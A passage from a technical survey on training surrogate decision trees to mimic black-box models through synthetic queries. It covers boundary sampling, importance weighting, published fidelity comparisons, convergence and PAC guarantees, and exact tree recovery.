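On a census data set of 48,842 people, the decision set matched a neural network's outputs with an F1 score of 0.741 with queries and 0.690 without them. When Lu and Ester gave the version without queries the same number of synthetic inputs at the start, it scored 0.735. Most of the improvement therefore came from having more labelled inputs, and only a little from choosing them during the search. The version with queries used fewer rules, 24 compared with 28, but this result comes from only one data set.

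The case for sampling at the boundary is clearer when a surrogate explains only one prediction. LIME, a popular method for this, draws inputs from across the data's range, gives more weight to those near the input being explained, and fits a linear model to the black box's outputs. Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018), in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, found that the linear model often followed the boundary's general direction but missed its direction near the input being explained.

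Laugel and colleagues first look for the part of the boundary nearest the input they are explaining. They draw inputs from a growing sphere around it until the black box gives one of them a different class. They then draw the surrogate's training inputs uniformly from a sphere around that point, so these inputs are likely to include both classes. They measured fidelity on inputs drawn uniformly around the original input. On a credit data set, their method averaged 0.85, compared with 0.67 for LIME and 0.70 for LIME with a narrower weighting. It also had the highest average on the other four data sets, although the narrower LIME came within 0.01 on one of them. These surrogates were linear, but the same sampler could supply training inputs for a small tree.

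### How boundary queries can give a leaf the wrong label

Boundary queries can distort the leaf labels of a surrogate tree for the whole model. Suppose 100 real rows reach a leaf, and the black box puts 80 of them in class A and 20 in class B. The algorithm adds 400 queries near the boundary, of which 120 get class A and 280 get class B. Class B now has 300 of the 500 inputs, so the leaf predicts B, which is wrong for about 80 per cent of the real inputs that reach it. If a tenth of all real inputs reach this leaf, the change of label alone lowers the tree's overall fidelity by 6 percentage points.

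The label changes once there are more than 150 queries in these proportions, because at 150 class A has 80 + 45 out of 250, which is exactly half. If the queries were evenly split between the classes, the label would never change, since class A would keep its lead of 60. But a boundary sampler that produces equal numbers of both classes overall may not do so within each leaf. When one of the tree's splits runs close to the boundary, most of the queries on the class A side can end up in the neighbouring leaf.

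Boundary queries also affect which node the tree splits next. The real rows in this leaf have a Gini impurity of 0.32, but the pooled inputs have an impurity of 0.48, which is close to the maximum. If only a few more splits are allowed, the algorithm may use one here when splitting another leaf would help more. ALBA pools real and synthetic inputs without weighting them, as does the version of ALPA that Arzamasov and colleagues tested. At ALPA's upper limit, there are five synthetic inputs for every two real ones.

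### Correcting the counts with weights

The standard remedy, importance weighting, gives each input a weight that depends on how much too often the algorithm samples its region. Let *p(x)* be the density of real inputs, *q(x)* the density from which the algorithm actually samples, and *f* the black box. The correct share of class A in a leaf *L* is

$$\Pr_p[f(x)=A \mid x\in L] = \frac{\int_L \mathbf{1}[f(x)=A]\,p(x)\,dx}{\int_L p(x)\,dx},$$

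where **1**[·] is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Multiplying and dividing by *q(x)* inside each integral changes nothing:

$$\int_L \mathbf{1}[f(x)=A]\,p(x)\,dx = \int_L \mathbf{1}[f(x)=A]\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,q(x)\,dx.$$

The right-hand side is now an average over inputs drawn from *q*, so the algorithm can estimate it from its own sample. With weights *w_i* = *p(x_i)/q(x_i)*, the estimated share is

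$$\hat{s}_A = \frac{\sum_{i\in L} w_i\,\mathbf{1}[f(x_i)=A]}{\sum_{i\in L} w_i}.$$

Any constant factor in *p* or *q* cancels, so it's enough to know each density up to a multiple.

Suppose that 28 of the leaf's 100 real rows lie in a band near the boundary and the other 72 lie elsewhere, where the black box always outputs A. All 400 queries fall in the band, and within it they are distributed like the real inputs.

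| | Near the boundary | Rest of the leaf |
|---|---|---|
| Real rows (class A) | 28 (8) | 72 (72) |
| Boundary queries (class A) | 400 (120) | 0 (0) |
| All inputs (class A) | 428 (128) | 72 (72) |
| Share of real rows | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| Share of all inputs | 0.856 | 0.144 |
| Weight per input | 0.28/0.856 = 0.327 | 0.72/0.144 = 5 |
| Weighted total for class A | 41.9 | 360 |

The weights add up to 500, so the estimated share of class A is 401.9/500, or about 80 per cent, and the leaf gets the right label again. The algorithm can still use all 428 inputs in the band to place a threshold.

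The same weights correct the gain from a split. Wherever the gain formula needs a class share or the probability of reaching a node, the algorithm adds up weights instead of counting inputs. Many CART implementations, including scikit-learn's, already accept a weight for each row. A method that samples in rounds must also track how *q* changes, because the right weight depends on where the algorithm concentrated its queries.

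### When the weights become unreliable

A few inputs with very large weights can dominate the estimate. A common way to check for this is the effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

which is roughly the number of ordinary draws from *p* that would give an equally precise estimate. It equals the number of inputs when all the weights are the same. In the worked example it is about 135, so for estimating class shares, the 400 boundary queries are worth only about 35 extra real rows.

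The effective sample size could be far smaller without the real rows. Suppose the algorithm uses only its 400 queries, and four of them (1 per cent) fall outside the band, where 72 per cent of real inputs lie. Those four each get a weight of 72 and the other 396 get about 0.28 each, so the effective sample size is less than 8.

The correction only works if *q* is above zero everywhere that real inputs occur, and a missing region can't be detected from the weights. If the sampler never leaves the band, all 400 queries get the same weight, which gives a perfect effective sample size of 400 but a wrong estimate of 30 per cent for class A's share. ALBA's synthetic inputs, for example, all fall in small boxes around the support vectors, so no weighting of them can recover the class shares outside those boxes.

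A simple safeguard is to draw a fixed fraction *α* of the inputs from *p*. Then *q* is at least *αp* everywhere, and no weight can exceed 1/*α*. In the worked example, the real rows are a fifth of the pool, so the largest weight is 5.

With many features, the weights can become very uneven even when the two distributions look similar. Suppose every feature is independent and normally distributed under both *p* and *q*, with the same standard deviation but means that differ by a tenth of a standard deviation. With one feature, 1,000 queries have an effective sample size of about 990, meaning they are about as informative as 990 ordinary draws. Each extra feature reduces the effective sample size by the same factor, so with *d* features it is about 1,000 × *e*^(−0.01*d*). For the diabetes data, which has 384 features, it is about 21.

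All this assumes that the algorithm can calculate both densities, but it often can't. It has to estimate *p* from the real rows, perhaps with the same Gaussian mixture that Bastani and colleagues use for sampling, and any error carries over to the weights. Near the edge of the data, where *p* is small, a modest absolute error can change a weight several times over. For ALBA, *q* is easy to calculate from the boxes around the support vectors. ALPA's synthetic inputs lie on lines between pairs of rows. With two or more features, a line has no area or volume, so the sampler has no ordinary density to divide by. Adding a little random noise to each input would give it one, but the weights would then depend heavily on the amount of noise.

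If the model answers queries quickly, it's easier to draw a second sample than to weight the boundary queries. The algorithm can use the boundary queries to propose thresholds, then draw fresh inputs from *p* by path-conditioned sampling to compare the proposed splits and label the leaves. With 1,000 fresh inputs in a leaf, the class shares are precise enough, and the boundary queries can't bias them. Weighting is most useful for slow models such as simulators, for which 1,000 extra queries per leaf might take too long.

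## How much fidelity do the extra queries add?

A surrogate tree grown with queries can match the model better than an ordinary tree because it learns from the model's outputs instead of the true labels, has more inputs to learn from, and may have inputs in more useful places. The first advantage doesn't require synthetic inputs, since the model can be run on the existing training rows. To measure what the synthetic inputs add, an experiment needs a comparison tree trained on the model's outputs for those rows.

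Training on the model's outputs instead of the true labels can raise fidelity a lot, even without extra queries. Suppose 13 training rows reach a leaf where the model predicts high risk for every patient, although only 60 per cent of such patients actually are. A tree trained on true labels gives the leaf the majority label of the 13 rows. There is a 23 per cent chance that most of them are low risk, in which case the leaf disagrees with the model on every input that reaches it. A tree trained on the model's outputs always labels this leaf high risk, as the model does.

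In another leaf, the model predicts high risk for 60 per cent of inputs and low risk for the rest. Relabelling doesn't help here, because the majority label among 13 model outputs is still wrong 23 per cent of the time. A wrong label reduces the leaf's fidelity from 60 to 40 per cent, so having too few rows lowers it by 4.6 percentage points on average. With 101 inputs the chance of a wrong label falls to about 2 per cent, and with 1,000 it is practically zero. Placing inputs better, for example near the decision boundary, mainly helps the algorithm choose thresholds.

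### Trepan against trees trained on true labels

Craven and Shavlik tested Trepan on data sets for four tasks: diagnosing heart disease, recognising promoters (stretches of DNA where the copying of a gene begins), recognising DNA that codes for proteins, and classifying members of Congress from their votes. The black boxes were neural networks with at most one hidden layer, of no more than 40 units. Craven and Shavlik used four-fold cross-validation on the protein data and ten-fold on the rest, testing on each tenth of the rows after training on the other nine.

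They compared Trepan with C4.5 and ID2-of-3, an algorithm by Murphy and Pazzani that also uses m-of-n tests. C4.5 and ID2-of-3 learned from the true labels, and cross-validation determined how heavily to prune their trees. All figures except the row counts are percentages on test data.

| Data set | Rows | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | ID2-of-3 accuracy | Trepan accuracy | Trepan fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
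| Heart disease | 303 | 84.5 | 71.0 | 74.6 | 81.8 | 94.1 |
| Promoters | 468 | 90.6 | 84.4 | 83.5 | 87.6 | 85.7 |
| Protein coding | 20,000 | 94.1 | 90.3 | 90.9 | 91.4 | 92.4 |
| Voting | 435 | 92.2 | 89.2 | 87.8 | 90.8 | 95.9 |

Trepan was more accurate than both other algorithms on every data set, and the differences were significant in paired t-tests on all but the promoters data. It didn't need more nodes. On the protein data, its trees averaged 10 internal nodes and C4.5's averaged 155, although Trepan's m-of-n tests are longer than C4.5's tests.

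Craven and Shavlik did not report fidelity for C4.5 or ID2-of-3, so their results don't show how large any gain in fidelity was. Trepan also differs from C4.5 in its labels, its inputs and the kind of test it uses. ID2-of-3's tests are more like Trepan's, and m-of-n tests alone did little for accuracy, with ID2-of-3 ranging from 1.4 points below C4.5 to 3.6 points above it. But Trepan and ID2-of-3 still differ in both labels and inputs, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two.

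The accuracy figures do put a ceiling on the fidelity of the other trees. Whenever a tree and the network give the same answer, they are both right or both wrong. Any difference in accuracy must therefore come from inputs on which they disagree, which gives

$$\text{fidelity} \le 1 - |\text{accuracy of network} - \text{accuracy of tree}|.$$

On the heart data, C4.5's fidelity was at most 100 − (84.5 − 71.0) = 86.5 per cent, and the same calculation gives a maximum of 90.1 per cent for ID2-of-3. Trepan's 94.1 per cent was therefore an improvement over both, though some or all of the gain could have come from the labels rather than the extra queries. On the voting data, ID2-of-3's maximum of 95.6 per cent is just below Trepan's 95.9. The other upper bounds are above Trepan's fidelity, so they don't show whether Trepan did better.

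The promoter results show why a gain in accuracy is a poor measure of a gain in fidelity. Trepan's trees disagreed with the networks on 14.3 per cent of test inputs but were only 3 points less accurate. With two classes, either the tree or the network must be right whenever they disagree, so the tree was right in about 40 per cent of the disagreements. Those correct answers raise the tree's accuracy but lower its fidelity.

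### CART trained on the model's outputs

Bastani and colleagues compared a tree algorithm that queries the black box on synthetic inputs with CART trained on the black box's outputs for the real training rows, a comparison that Trepan's results lack. Both algorithms could grow trees of up to 31 nodes, and the querying algorithm used 2,000 synthetic inputs to estimate each gain and each leaf label. Since both trees learned from the black box's outputs, the source of the labels can't explain a difference between them.

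The 2017 version of the paper covers 15 problems. Twelve come from six small data sets, each used to train a random forest of 1,000 trees and a neural network with 500 hidden units. The other three are control policies, which choose actions in simple simulated tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart. Bastani and colleagues trained on 70 per cent of the rows, tested on the remaining 30 per cent and averaged over 10 random splits. This table gives nine of the 15 results, all measured against the black box's outputs on test data. Higher is better for F1 and agreement, and lower is better for squared error.

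| Data set | Rows | Black box | Measure | Tree with queries | CART |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate cancer | 97 | forest | F1 | 0.900 | 0.818 |
| Wine origin | 178 | forest | F1 | 0.938 | 0.890 |
| Dermatology | 366 | neural network | F1 | 0.997 | 0.964 |
| Dermatology | 366 | forest | F1 | 0.970 | 0.967 |
| Breast cancer | 569 | forest | F1 | 0.957 | 0.945 |
| Student grades | 382 | forest | squared error | 0.40 | 0.64 |
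| Car fuel economy | 398 | forest | squared error | 2.29 | 2.51 |
| Pole on a cart | 100 | control policy | agreement | 86.8% | 83.8% |
| Pendulum | 100 | control policy | squared error | 0.56 | 1.66 |

The tree with queries did better on all 15 problems. Bastani and colleagues report no significance tests, but such a consistent result is unlikely to be luck. Even if we count each data set only once, the tree with queries did better on all nine, which would happen 1 time in 512 if the queries made no difference.

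The size of the gain is much less certain. On the eight classification problems, the F1 gain ranged from 0.003 to 0.082, with a median of about 0.017. The largest gain was on the prostate data, where each test set holds only about 29 patients. The 3-point gain on the pole-balancing policy amounts to about one state in a test set of 30. Averaging over random splits helps, but the splits all draw on the same 97 patients or 100 states.

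The training scores suggest that the extra queries help by reducing overfitting. On the breast cancer data, CART's F1 was 0.999 on its training rows but only about 0.95 on the test rows, while the tree with queries scored about 0.96 on both. On the prostate data, CART dropped much further, from 0.981 in training to about 0.82 on the test rows. CART had fitted chance patterns in its few training rows, even though the labels were the black-box model's own outputs and contained no noise from the true outcomes.

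A better baseline might have narrowed the difference. Bastani and colleagues limited the size of the CART trees but mention no pruning, whereas Craven and Shavlik pruned theirs. Pruning could remove some of the splits that fit chance patterns in the training data, though it wouldn't supply the missing information about the model. Arzamasov and colleagues complain that evaluations of methods like these are often inconclusive, and the apparent lack of pruning is one reason to be careful here.

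Fidelity on the test rows may also be a poor guide to how much the queries help in practice. In the pole-balancing task, the original policy earned a reward of 200. When the trees controlled the cart, the one trained with queries earned 190 and the CART tree earned 35.6, although their agreement with the policy differed by only 3 points. For the pendulum, queries cut the squared error by two-thirds, but the reward improved only from −1,432 to −1,227, still far from the policy's −638. A wrong action can lead to states that the policy rarely visits, where a tree trained on 70 states has little relevant data, so a few disagreements can lower the reward far more than the average fidelity suggests.

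### More inputs or better-placed ones?

The method and CART differ in both the number of inputs and where those inputs are placed, so comparing them does not show the effect of each. A later version of the paper helps to separate the two effects by comparing the method with born-again trees at a range of tree sizes. Both methods draw inputs from the same Gaussian mixture, but fewer of the born-again method's inputs reach the deeper nodes, and its trees had lower median fidelity over 20 random splits.

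This benefit comes from where the inputs are placed only in a limited sense, because within a node both methods draw inputs from the same distribution. A born-again algorithm could in principle reach the same fidelity by drawing enough inputs to fill every node.

Lu and Ester came closest to testing the effect of input placement while holding the number of inputs fixed. In their experiment, 88 per cent of the gain in F1 came from having more inputs and 12 per cent from choosing them during the search. They used a set of rules as the surrogate and tested it on one data set, so this split may not hold for trees.

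A better choice of training points can also help, even without new inputs. *Learning Interpretable Models Using Uncertainty Oracles* (2019) resamples the existing training rows according to an accurate model's uncertainty, which often makes small trees more accurate. The gain in fidelity for a surrogate tree may be smaller, though.

| Comparison | Labels | Number of inputs | Placement of inputs |
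|---|---|---|---|
| Trepan and C4.5 or ID2-of-3 (Craven and Shavlik) | different | different | different |
| Tree with queries and CART (Bastani and colleagues) | same | different | different |
| Tree with queries and born-again tree (Bastani and colleagues) | same | different in each node | same distribution within a node |
| Inputs chosen during the search and inputs added at the start (Lu and Ester) | same | same | different |

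Neither Craven and Shavlik nor Bastani and colleagues report a comparison between CART trained on the true labels and CART trained on the model's outputs for the same rows. This comparison would be easy to run, and it would measure the effect of the labels without any synthetic inputs.

The effect of the extra queries is harder to isolate in published results for boundary sampling. Martens and colleagues report that ALBA improved accuracy and comprehensibility on several public data sets, with support vector machines as the black boxes. But ALBA also replaces the data's labels near the decision boundary, where they say most of the noise lies, with the support vector machine's outputs. This relabeling could improve the extracted rules even without the synthetic inputs, and higher accuracy does not necessarily mean higher fidelity.

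The evidence for ALPA is broader. *Active learning-based pedagogical rule extraction* reports that ALPA was significantly better than traditional rule learners in both accuracy and fidelity across 25 data sets. But rule learners traditionally train on the true labels. If they did so here, the comparison combines all three sources of gain, as Trepan's does.

ALPA's gains may be consistent with the lower accuracy that Arzamasov and colleagues tended to find when they trained small CART trees on its inputs. Inputs near the boundary can lead a small tree to use its few splits there, whereas ordinary rule learners have no size limit unless the user sets one. Also, Arzamasov and colleagues measured accuracy, which can fall while fidelity rises if the tree copies more of the model's mistakes.

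Saadallah and Morik tested their iterative sampler on several real data sets, mainly with decision trees as surrogates, and describe it as more robust than traditional ways of training a surrogate. Comparing its surrogates with one trained on the original rows would again change both the number of inputs and their placement. Measuring the effect of the sampler's placement alone would require giving the traditional surrogate the same number of synthetic inputs, as Lu and Ester did.

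### When should the gain be large?

A tree disagrees with the model partly because its size is limited, and even the best tree with 16 leaves may be too simple. Greedy growth adds to the disagreement, because a series of individually good splits may not produce the best tree of that size. The rest comes from choosing splits and leaf labels with too few inputs. More queries reduce only this last part. Greedy growth needs a different remedy, and Vidal and Ferry point out that optimal-tree solvers could train on a model's outputs instead of the true labels.

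The model from the previous section, which predicts high risk when two features between 0 and 1 add up to more than 1, illustrates the effect of tree size. A tree with a single test can match it on at most 75 per cent of the square of possible inputs, with the threshold at 0.5. If a shortage of data moves the threshold to 0.6, fidelity falls only to 74 per cent, so even an unlimited number of queries would raise it by just one percentage point.

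The tree with four columns and eight leaves can reach 93.75 per cent fidelity. If the threshold in each column is off by the same 0.1, fidelity falls four points to 89.75 per cent. Errors of this size are also more likely in the larger tree, because it has only about a quarter of the training rows for placing each column's threshold. It therefore has more to gain from extra queries.

Bastani and colleagues found this pattern on the three problems where they varied tree size: forests and networks trained on the breast cancer data, and forests trained on the prostate data. Queries helped at every size, and helped more as the trees grew. Once CART matches the model on every training row, it can't learn anything more about the model by adding nodes, while an algorithm with queries can keep refining its tree.

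The number of training rows should matter for the same reason. The prostate experiment had about 68 training patients for up to 16 leaves, or roughly four per leaf. The breast cancer experiment had about 25 per leaf, and with a forest as the black box its gain was 0.012, compared with 0.082 in the prostate experiment. By the earlier calculation, 101 rows per leaf would make a wrong label unlikely even where the model's outputs split 60 to 40. A tree with 16 leaves of equal size would need about 1,600 training rows to reach that number. With tens of thousands of rows, a tree this small should gain little from synthetic inputs unless the reader cares about a group with few rows.

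However, row counts don't predict the gain very well. The prostate gain was only 0.022 when the model was a neural network instead of a forest. On the same dermatology patients, the gain was 0.003 for forests and 0.033 for networks. A shortage of rows does little harm when the model's outputs are nearly constant within each leaf, because a few rows are then enough to label the leaf. If the model gives one class to 90 per cent of the inputs in a leaf, the majority class among 13 rows will be wrong about once in 10,000 times.

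A shortage of rows also makes the synthetic inputs less reliable. For the prostate data, Bastani and colleagues fitted a mixture of 50 Gaussians to those 68 or so patients, which means many of the Gaussians must have covered only one or two people. The resulting tree still beat CART on real patients it hadn't seen, so on average the added inputs helped more than they hurt in this case.

### How current is the evidence?

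The main comparisons are old, dating from the mid-1990s to 2020, and use small data sets. Those that Bastani and colleagues used for CART have at most 569 rows, and Trepan's largest has only 20,000. I found no comparison from 2025 or 2026 that trains surrogate trees with and without synthetic queries under otherwise equal conditions.

The closest recent work, *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025), studies attackers who try to copy a model through its public interface. Each query returns a counterfactual, an altered version of the input that gets a different prediction. The paper's attack, TRA, reached higher fidelity with fewer queries than existing attacks when copying decision trees trained on census and criminal-justice data. It also needed orders of magnitude fewer queries than an older attack, PathFinding, to reproduce a tree exactly. This is strong evidence that the choice of queries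 can matter, but the conditions are unusually favourable because the hidden models are themselves trees or forests, so an exact tree copy exists, and because a counterfactual reveals more about the decision boundary than a class label does.

*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026) had a language model and an analyst build surrogates for 32 clinical models through queries alone. The language model's surrogates differed from the originals by an average of 0.126 in log-odds and the analyst's by 0.186, or roughly 13 and 20 per cent in the predicted odds. The language model's surrogates were least faithful for neural networks, although the experimenters had expected tree models to be hardest to describe. Access to the weights added little for two of the networks, raising the average *R*² (the share of variation that the surrogate reproduces)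 from 0.947 to 0.951. The experiment did not include surrogates built from existing data alone, so it does not show how much fidelity the extra queries added.

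## What can be guaranteed about the tree, and would a second run give the same one?

With enough queries per node, the algorithm of Bastani and colleagues grows nearly the same tree on every run. That tree is the exact greedy tree, the one that unlimited queries from the same sampling distribution would produce. Their proof covers a wide range of black-box models, but it doesn't show how many queries are enough, and the exact greedy tree may be a poor copy of the model.

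### Convergence to the exact greedy tree

Write *T\** for the exact greedy tree, *T̂* for the tree grown from *n* inputs per node, and *P* for the sampling distribution. The theorem is that for any *ε* and *δ* above zero, some *n* is large enough that

$$\Pr\Big[\Pr_{x\sim P}[\hat T(x)=T^*(x)] \ge 1-\varepsilon\Big] \ge 1-\delta.$$

The inner probability is over new inputs from *P*, and the outer one is over the random inputs used to grow the tree. With *ε* = 0.01 and *δ* = 0.05, at least 95 per cent of runs give a tree that agrees with *T\** on at least 99 per cent of inputs.

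The theorem needs three assumptions. First, the density of *P* must be continuous and bounded, and zero outside some finite range. A Gaussian never reaches zero, so Bastani and colleagues suggest cutting off its far tails, which barely changes either tree. Second, a single test must have the highest gain at each node, and a single class must be the most common at each leaf, with no ties. Third, to keep the proof simple, they assume that both trees have every possible node down to a fixed depth.

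The proof is difficult because a threshold is a continuous number, so its estimate is never exactly right. If *T\** splits age at 50 and *T̂* splits it at 50.3, everyone between those ages goes down the wrong branch. But because the density is bounded, their share of the population shrinks to zero as the two thresholds converge.

Those misrouted inputs slightly change the mix that reaches the next node, and therefore the gains there. Since the best test beats every clearly different test by some margin, a small enough change can't alter the choice of feature and can only move the threshold a little. Bastani and colleagues use this to show that the distribution of inputs reaching each node of *T̂* converges to that of the matching node of *T\**. The leaf labels then match too, so the two trees can disagree only on misrouted inputs. With *K* leaves, keeping the misrouted share at each leaf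 below *ε*/*K* keeps the total disagreement below *ε*.

The fidelity of *T̂* to the black-box model is therefore within *ε* of that of *T\**. If *T\** matches the model on 75 per cent of inputs, more queries will bring *T̂* only to about 75 per cent.

### A model that defeats greedy growth

The exact greedy tree can be as bad as guessing. An example is a model with two independent features, each uniform between 0 and 1, that predicts high risk when exactly one of them is above 0.5 (an exclusive-or pattern).

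| | Second feature at most 0.5 | Second feature above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| **First feature at most 0.5** | low | high |
| **First feature above 0.5** | high | low |

A tree with three tests matches this model perfectly. It cuts the first feature at 0.5, then the second at 0.5 on each side. But greedy growth never makes the first cut. Wherever it cuts the first feature, half the inputs on each side still have a second feature above 0.5, so the model still predicts high risk for half of them. The impurity stays at 0.5, so the gain is zero. The same is true of cutting the second feature. The algorithm stops when the best gain is zero, which leaves a single leaf with 50 per cent fidelity.

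Strictly speaking, the theorem doesn't cover this model, because every test ties at zero gain and the two classes tie for the label. A slight imbalance breaks the ties. Suppose the first feature is above 0.5 with probability *p* = 0.51 and the second with probability *q* = 0.52. The gain from cutting the first feature at 0.5 is

$$2p(1-p)(1-2q)^2 \approx 0.0008,$$

and the gain from cutting the second is about 0.0002. There is now a single best test, and the theorem applies. The test is nearly useless by itself, since it raises fidelity only from 50 to 52 per cent. The next two tests would raise it to 100 per cent, so the exact greedy tree with four leaves is now perfect.

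That first test is hard to find from a sample. With 1,000 queries, a cut on a feature that the model ignores has an estimated gain of about 0.0005 by chance. If there were 384 such features, as many as in the diabetes data, the largest estimated gain among them would be about 0.005, or six times the true gain of the right test. The algorithm would almost certainly start with an irrelevant feature and then face the same problem in both children. The right test would stand out only after tens of thousands of queries at the root. The theorem still holds, but it is little help with a budget of 1,000 queries per node.

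Looking more than one test ahead solves this problem. Vidal and Ferry describe SPLIT, a 2025 method that finds the best upper levels of a tree by exact optimisation and switches to greedy splitting near the leaves. Like other optimal-tree methods, it could train a tree on a black-box model's outputs.

### Testing a finished tree

It is much easier to guarantee something about a tree once it exists. Draw *m* new inputs from the sampling distribution, run the tree and the model on all of them, and record the share *F̂* on which they agree. If *F* is the true fidelity, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, gives

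$$\Pr\big[\,|\hat F - F| \ge t\,\big] \le 2e^{-2mt^2}.$$

Setting *t* = 0.05 and the right-hand side to 0.05 gives *m* = ln(40)/(2 × 0.05²) = 737.8, so 738 queries are enough to estimate fidelity within 5 points with 95 per cent confidence. If the tree agrees with the model on 90 per cent of them, its true fidelity is between 85 and 95 per cent, at the same confidence level.

The test needs 738 queries regardless of the number of features, the size of the tree or how it was grown. A test of that size would immediately expose the exclusive-or failure. Narrowing the margin to 1 point takes 25 times as many queries, or 18,445. The result applies only to the distribution from which the test inputs were drawn.

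Held-out real rows can be used in the same way, but there may be few of them. The diabetes data had 174 test patients, which gives a margin of about plus or minus 10 points for simple agreement. The fidelity gains on most of the small data sets in the previous section were well below that, although averaging over repeated splits makes those comparisons somewhat more precise than a single test set would.

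The test inputs must be new. If someone grows 100 trees and keeps the one with the best test score, that score is probably too high, because luck helps decide which tree wins. Being 95 per cent confident that all 100 scores are within 5 percentage points of their true values takes 1,659 queries, which comes from replacing the 2 in Hoeffding's inequality with 200. This is a little more than twice the number needed for one tree.

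### A guarantee that covers every candidate tree

A tree-growing algorithm in effect uses its training inputs to choose from a huge number of possible trees, so a guarantee based on those same inputs has to cover every tree it might have chosen. Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues (2024) derive such a guarantee in *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers*. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", where "approximately correct" means that the tree disagrees with the model on at most a share *ε* of inputs, and "probably" means with probability at least 1 − *δ*.

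The simplest case is a tree that makes no mistakes on the sample. A bad tree, meaning one that disagrees with the model on more than a share *ε* of inputs, matches it on all *m* sampled inputs with probability below (1 − *ε*)^*m*, which is at most *e*^(−*εm*). If there are |*H*| candidate trees, the chance that any bad one survives is at most |*H*| times that. Setting this equal to *δ* gives

$$m \ge \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{|H|}{\delta}.$$

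Ozaki and colleagues used *ε* = 0.2 and *δ* = 0.1 in their experiments. For a single tree chosen in advance, those values require only 12 queries. But a tree that is wrong on 20 per cent of inputs has about a 7 per cent chance of matching the black box on all 12. With hundreds of thousands of candidates, tens of thousands of such trees could pass.

The table shows what is required for models with 22 yes/no features, the number in their experiments. The calculation includes every tree shape, every choice of features and every way of labelling the leaves.

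| Trees covered | Number of trees | Queries for fidelity within 5 points, 95% confidence | Queries for fidelity of at least 80%, 90% confidence, if the tree makes no mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One finished tree | 1 | 738 | 12 |
| All trees with 3 tests | 851,840 | 3,469 | 80 |
| All trees with 18 tests | about 4 × 10³⁸ | 18,497 | 456 |

A guarantee that covers every candidate tree requires more inputs, but the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of trees. The guarantee doesn't require setting aside fresh inputs, and it holds however the algorithm searches. It does require a finite number of candidates, so one would first have to restrict the thresholds for numerical features to a grid, because there are infinitely many possible thresholds.

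A small surrogate rarely matches every sampled input, so Ozaki and colleagues allow up to *k* mistakes. Their condition, for *m* of at least *k*/*ε*, is

$$m \ge \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left[\ln\frac{|H|\,(k+1)\,\varepsilon^{1-k}}{\delta}+k\right]+k.$$

Their sample sizes range from 124, for trees with 3 tests and no mistakes, to 546, for trees with 18 tests and 15 mistakes. Each extra mistake allowed adds about 15 queries. The guarantee is cautious, since with 546 queries it promises 80 per cent fidelity only if the tree is wrong on at most 2.7 per cent of its training inputs.

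One step of the proof fails when *k* is 0, which makes the required number of queries about 8 too low at *ε* = 0.2. For larger *k*, the proof replaces *m* with its smallest permitted value at a point where a larger *m* would make the condition stricter. Ozaki and colleagues also take the number of trees with 18 tests to be 18²², or about 4 × 10²⁷, far below the full count. A safer *m* keeps |*H*| times the binomial probability of at most *k* mistakes in *m* tries, with probability *ε* of a mistake on each try, no higher than *δ*. With the full count of trees, this gives about 620 queries instead of 546.

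Their application, a study of gender bias in language models, had only 360 valid inputs. Several of the sample sizes were larger than that, so running each model once on every input would have taken fewer queries and given the tree's exact fidelity. The bound is more useful when there are too many inputs to list.

Ozaki and colleagues assume that the black-box model is itself one of the candidate trees. This ensures that some candidate makes few enough mistakes to qualify. If the best tree of the permitted size disagrees with a neural network on a tenth of inputs, it will make about 55 mistakes in 546 queries, and the theorem's guarantee won't cover it. The argument that bad trees rarely survive doesn't depend on the assumption.

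Like CART, Ozaki and colleagues' algorithm, TREPAC, draws all its inputs before it grows the tree, so its deeper nodes run short of data. They suggest adding Trepan's path-conditioned sampling, but they expect the analysis to be complex, because sampling inside a node changes the distribution that the bound relies on. A practical alternative is to grow the tree with path-conditioned sampling and then test it on 738 fresh inputs from the whole distribution.

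### When the model has a known structure

With numerical features, no finite number of queries can prove that a tree matches an arbitrary model everywhere, because the model might behave differently in a small region that no query has reached. An exact guarantee requires knowing something about what kind of model it is.

Suppose the black box is known to be a decision tree of depth *d* over *n* yes/no features. If every branch has the full depth, the tree has 2^*d* − 1 tests and 2^*d* leaves, so the number of possible trees is

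$$n^{\,2^d-1}\cdot 2^{\,2^d}.$$

For three features and a depth of two, there are 3³ × 2⁴ = 432 possible trees. Each query rules out every tree that would have given a different answer. If a query could always eliminate half of the remaining trees, nine queries would be enough, because 2⁹ = 512 is greater than 432.

*Approximate Optimal Active Learning of Decision Trees* (Huang and Jin, 2025) describes a learner built on this principle. The learner represents all the remaining trees as one logical formula instead of listing them. For each input not yet queried, a counting program estimates how many remaining trees would output 0 and how many would output 1. The learner queries the input for which the two estimates are closest to equal, then adds the answer to the formula as a new constraint. In an example that starts with 432 trees, the number left after each query was 216, 108, 72, 35, 17,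 9 and 1.

Sometimes the count stops falling while many trees remain. This can happen because differently arranged trees compute the same function, so no query can distinguish them. The learner then uses a SAT solver, a program that determines whether a logical formula can be true, to look for an input for which two remaining trees give different outputs. If no such input exists, every remaining tree is an exact copy. In the largest test, with five features and a depth of four, the learner stopped with about 41 million trees left, all equivalent.

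That test began with 2 × 10¹⁵ possible trees and took 26 queries, but five yes/no features allow only 32 different inputs, so querying all of them would also have recovered the function. Choosing a single query took up to about 4,000 seconds, because the program has to count trees for every input it hasn't yet tried. Huang and Jin don't prove a worst-case limit on the number of queries, and they assume the answers contain no errors. For now, the method is a proof of principle rather than a practical way to explain a large model.

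Recovering a model through queries is also a way to copy it. Active learning aims to learn as much as possible from each answer, which helps someone trying to duplicate a commercial model as much as someone trying to explain it. A copy only has to behave like the original, while an explanation also has to be short enough to read. But an owner who lets auditors ask enough questions to build a faithful surrogate has given them much of what they need to reproduce the model.

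A random forest also has a known structure. Its trees split features at thresholds that together divide the input space into cells where the forest's prediction is constant. A single tree can therefore match the forest exactly. *Born-Again Tree Ensembles* gives an algorithm for finding the smallest such tree. It builds the best tree for each block of cells from the best trees for smaller blocks, skipping blocks that can't improve the result. The algorithm needs the thresholds from inside the forest, so it can't be used with query access alone.

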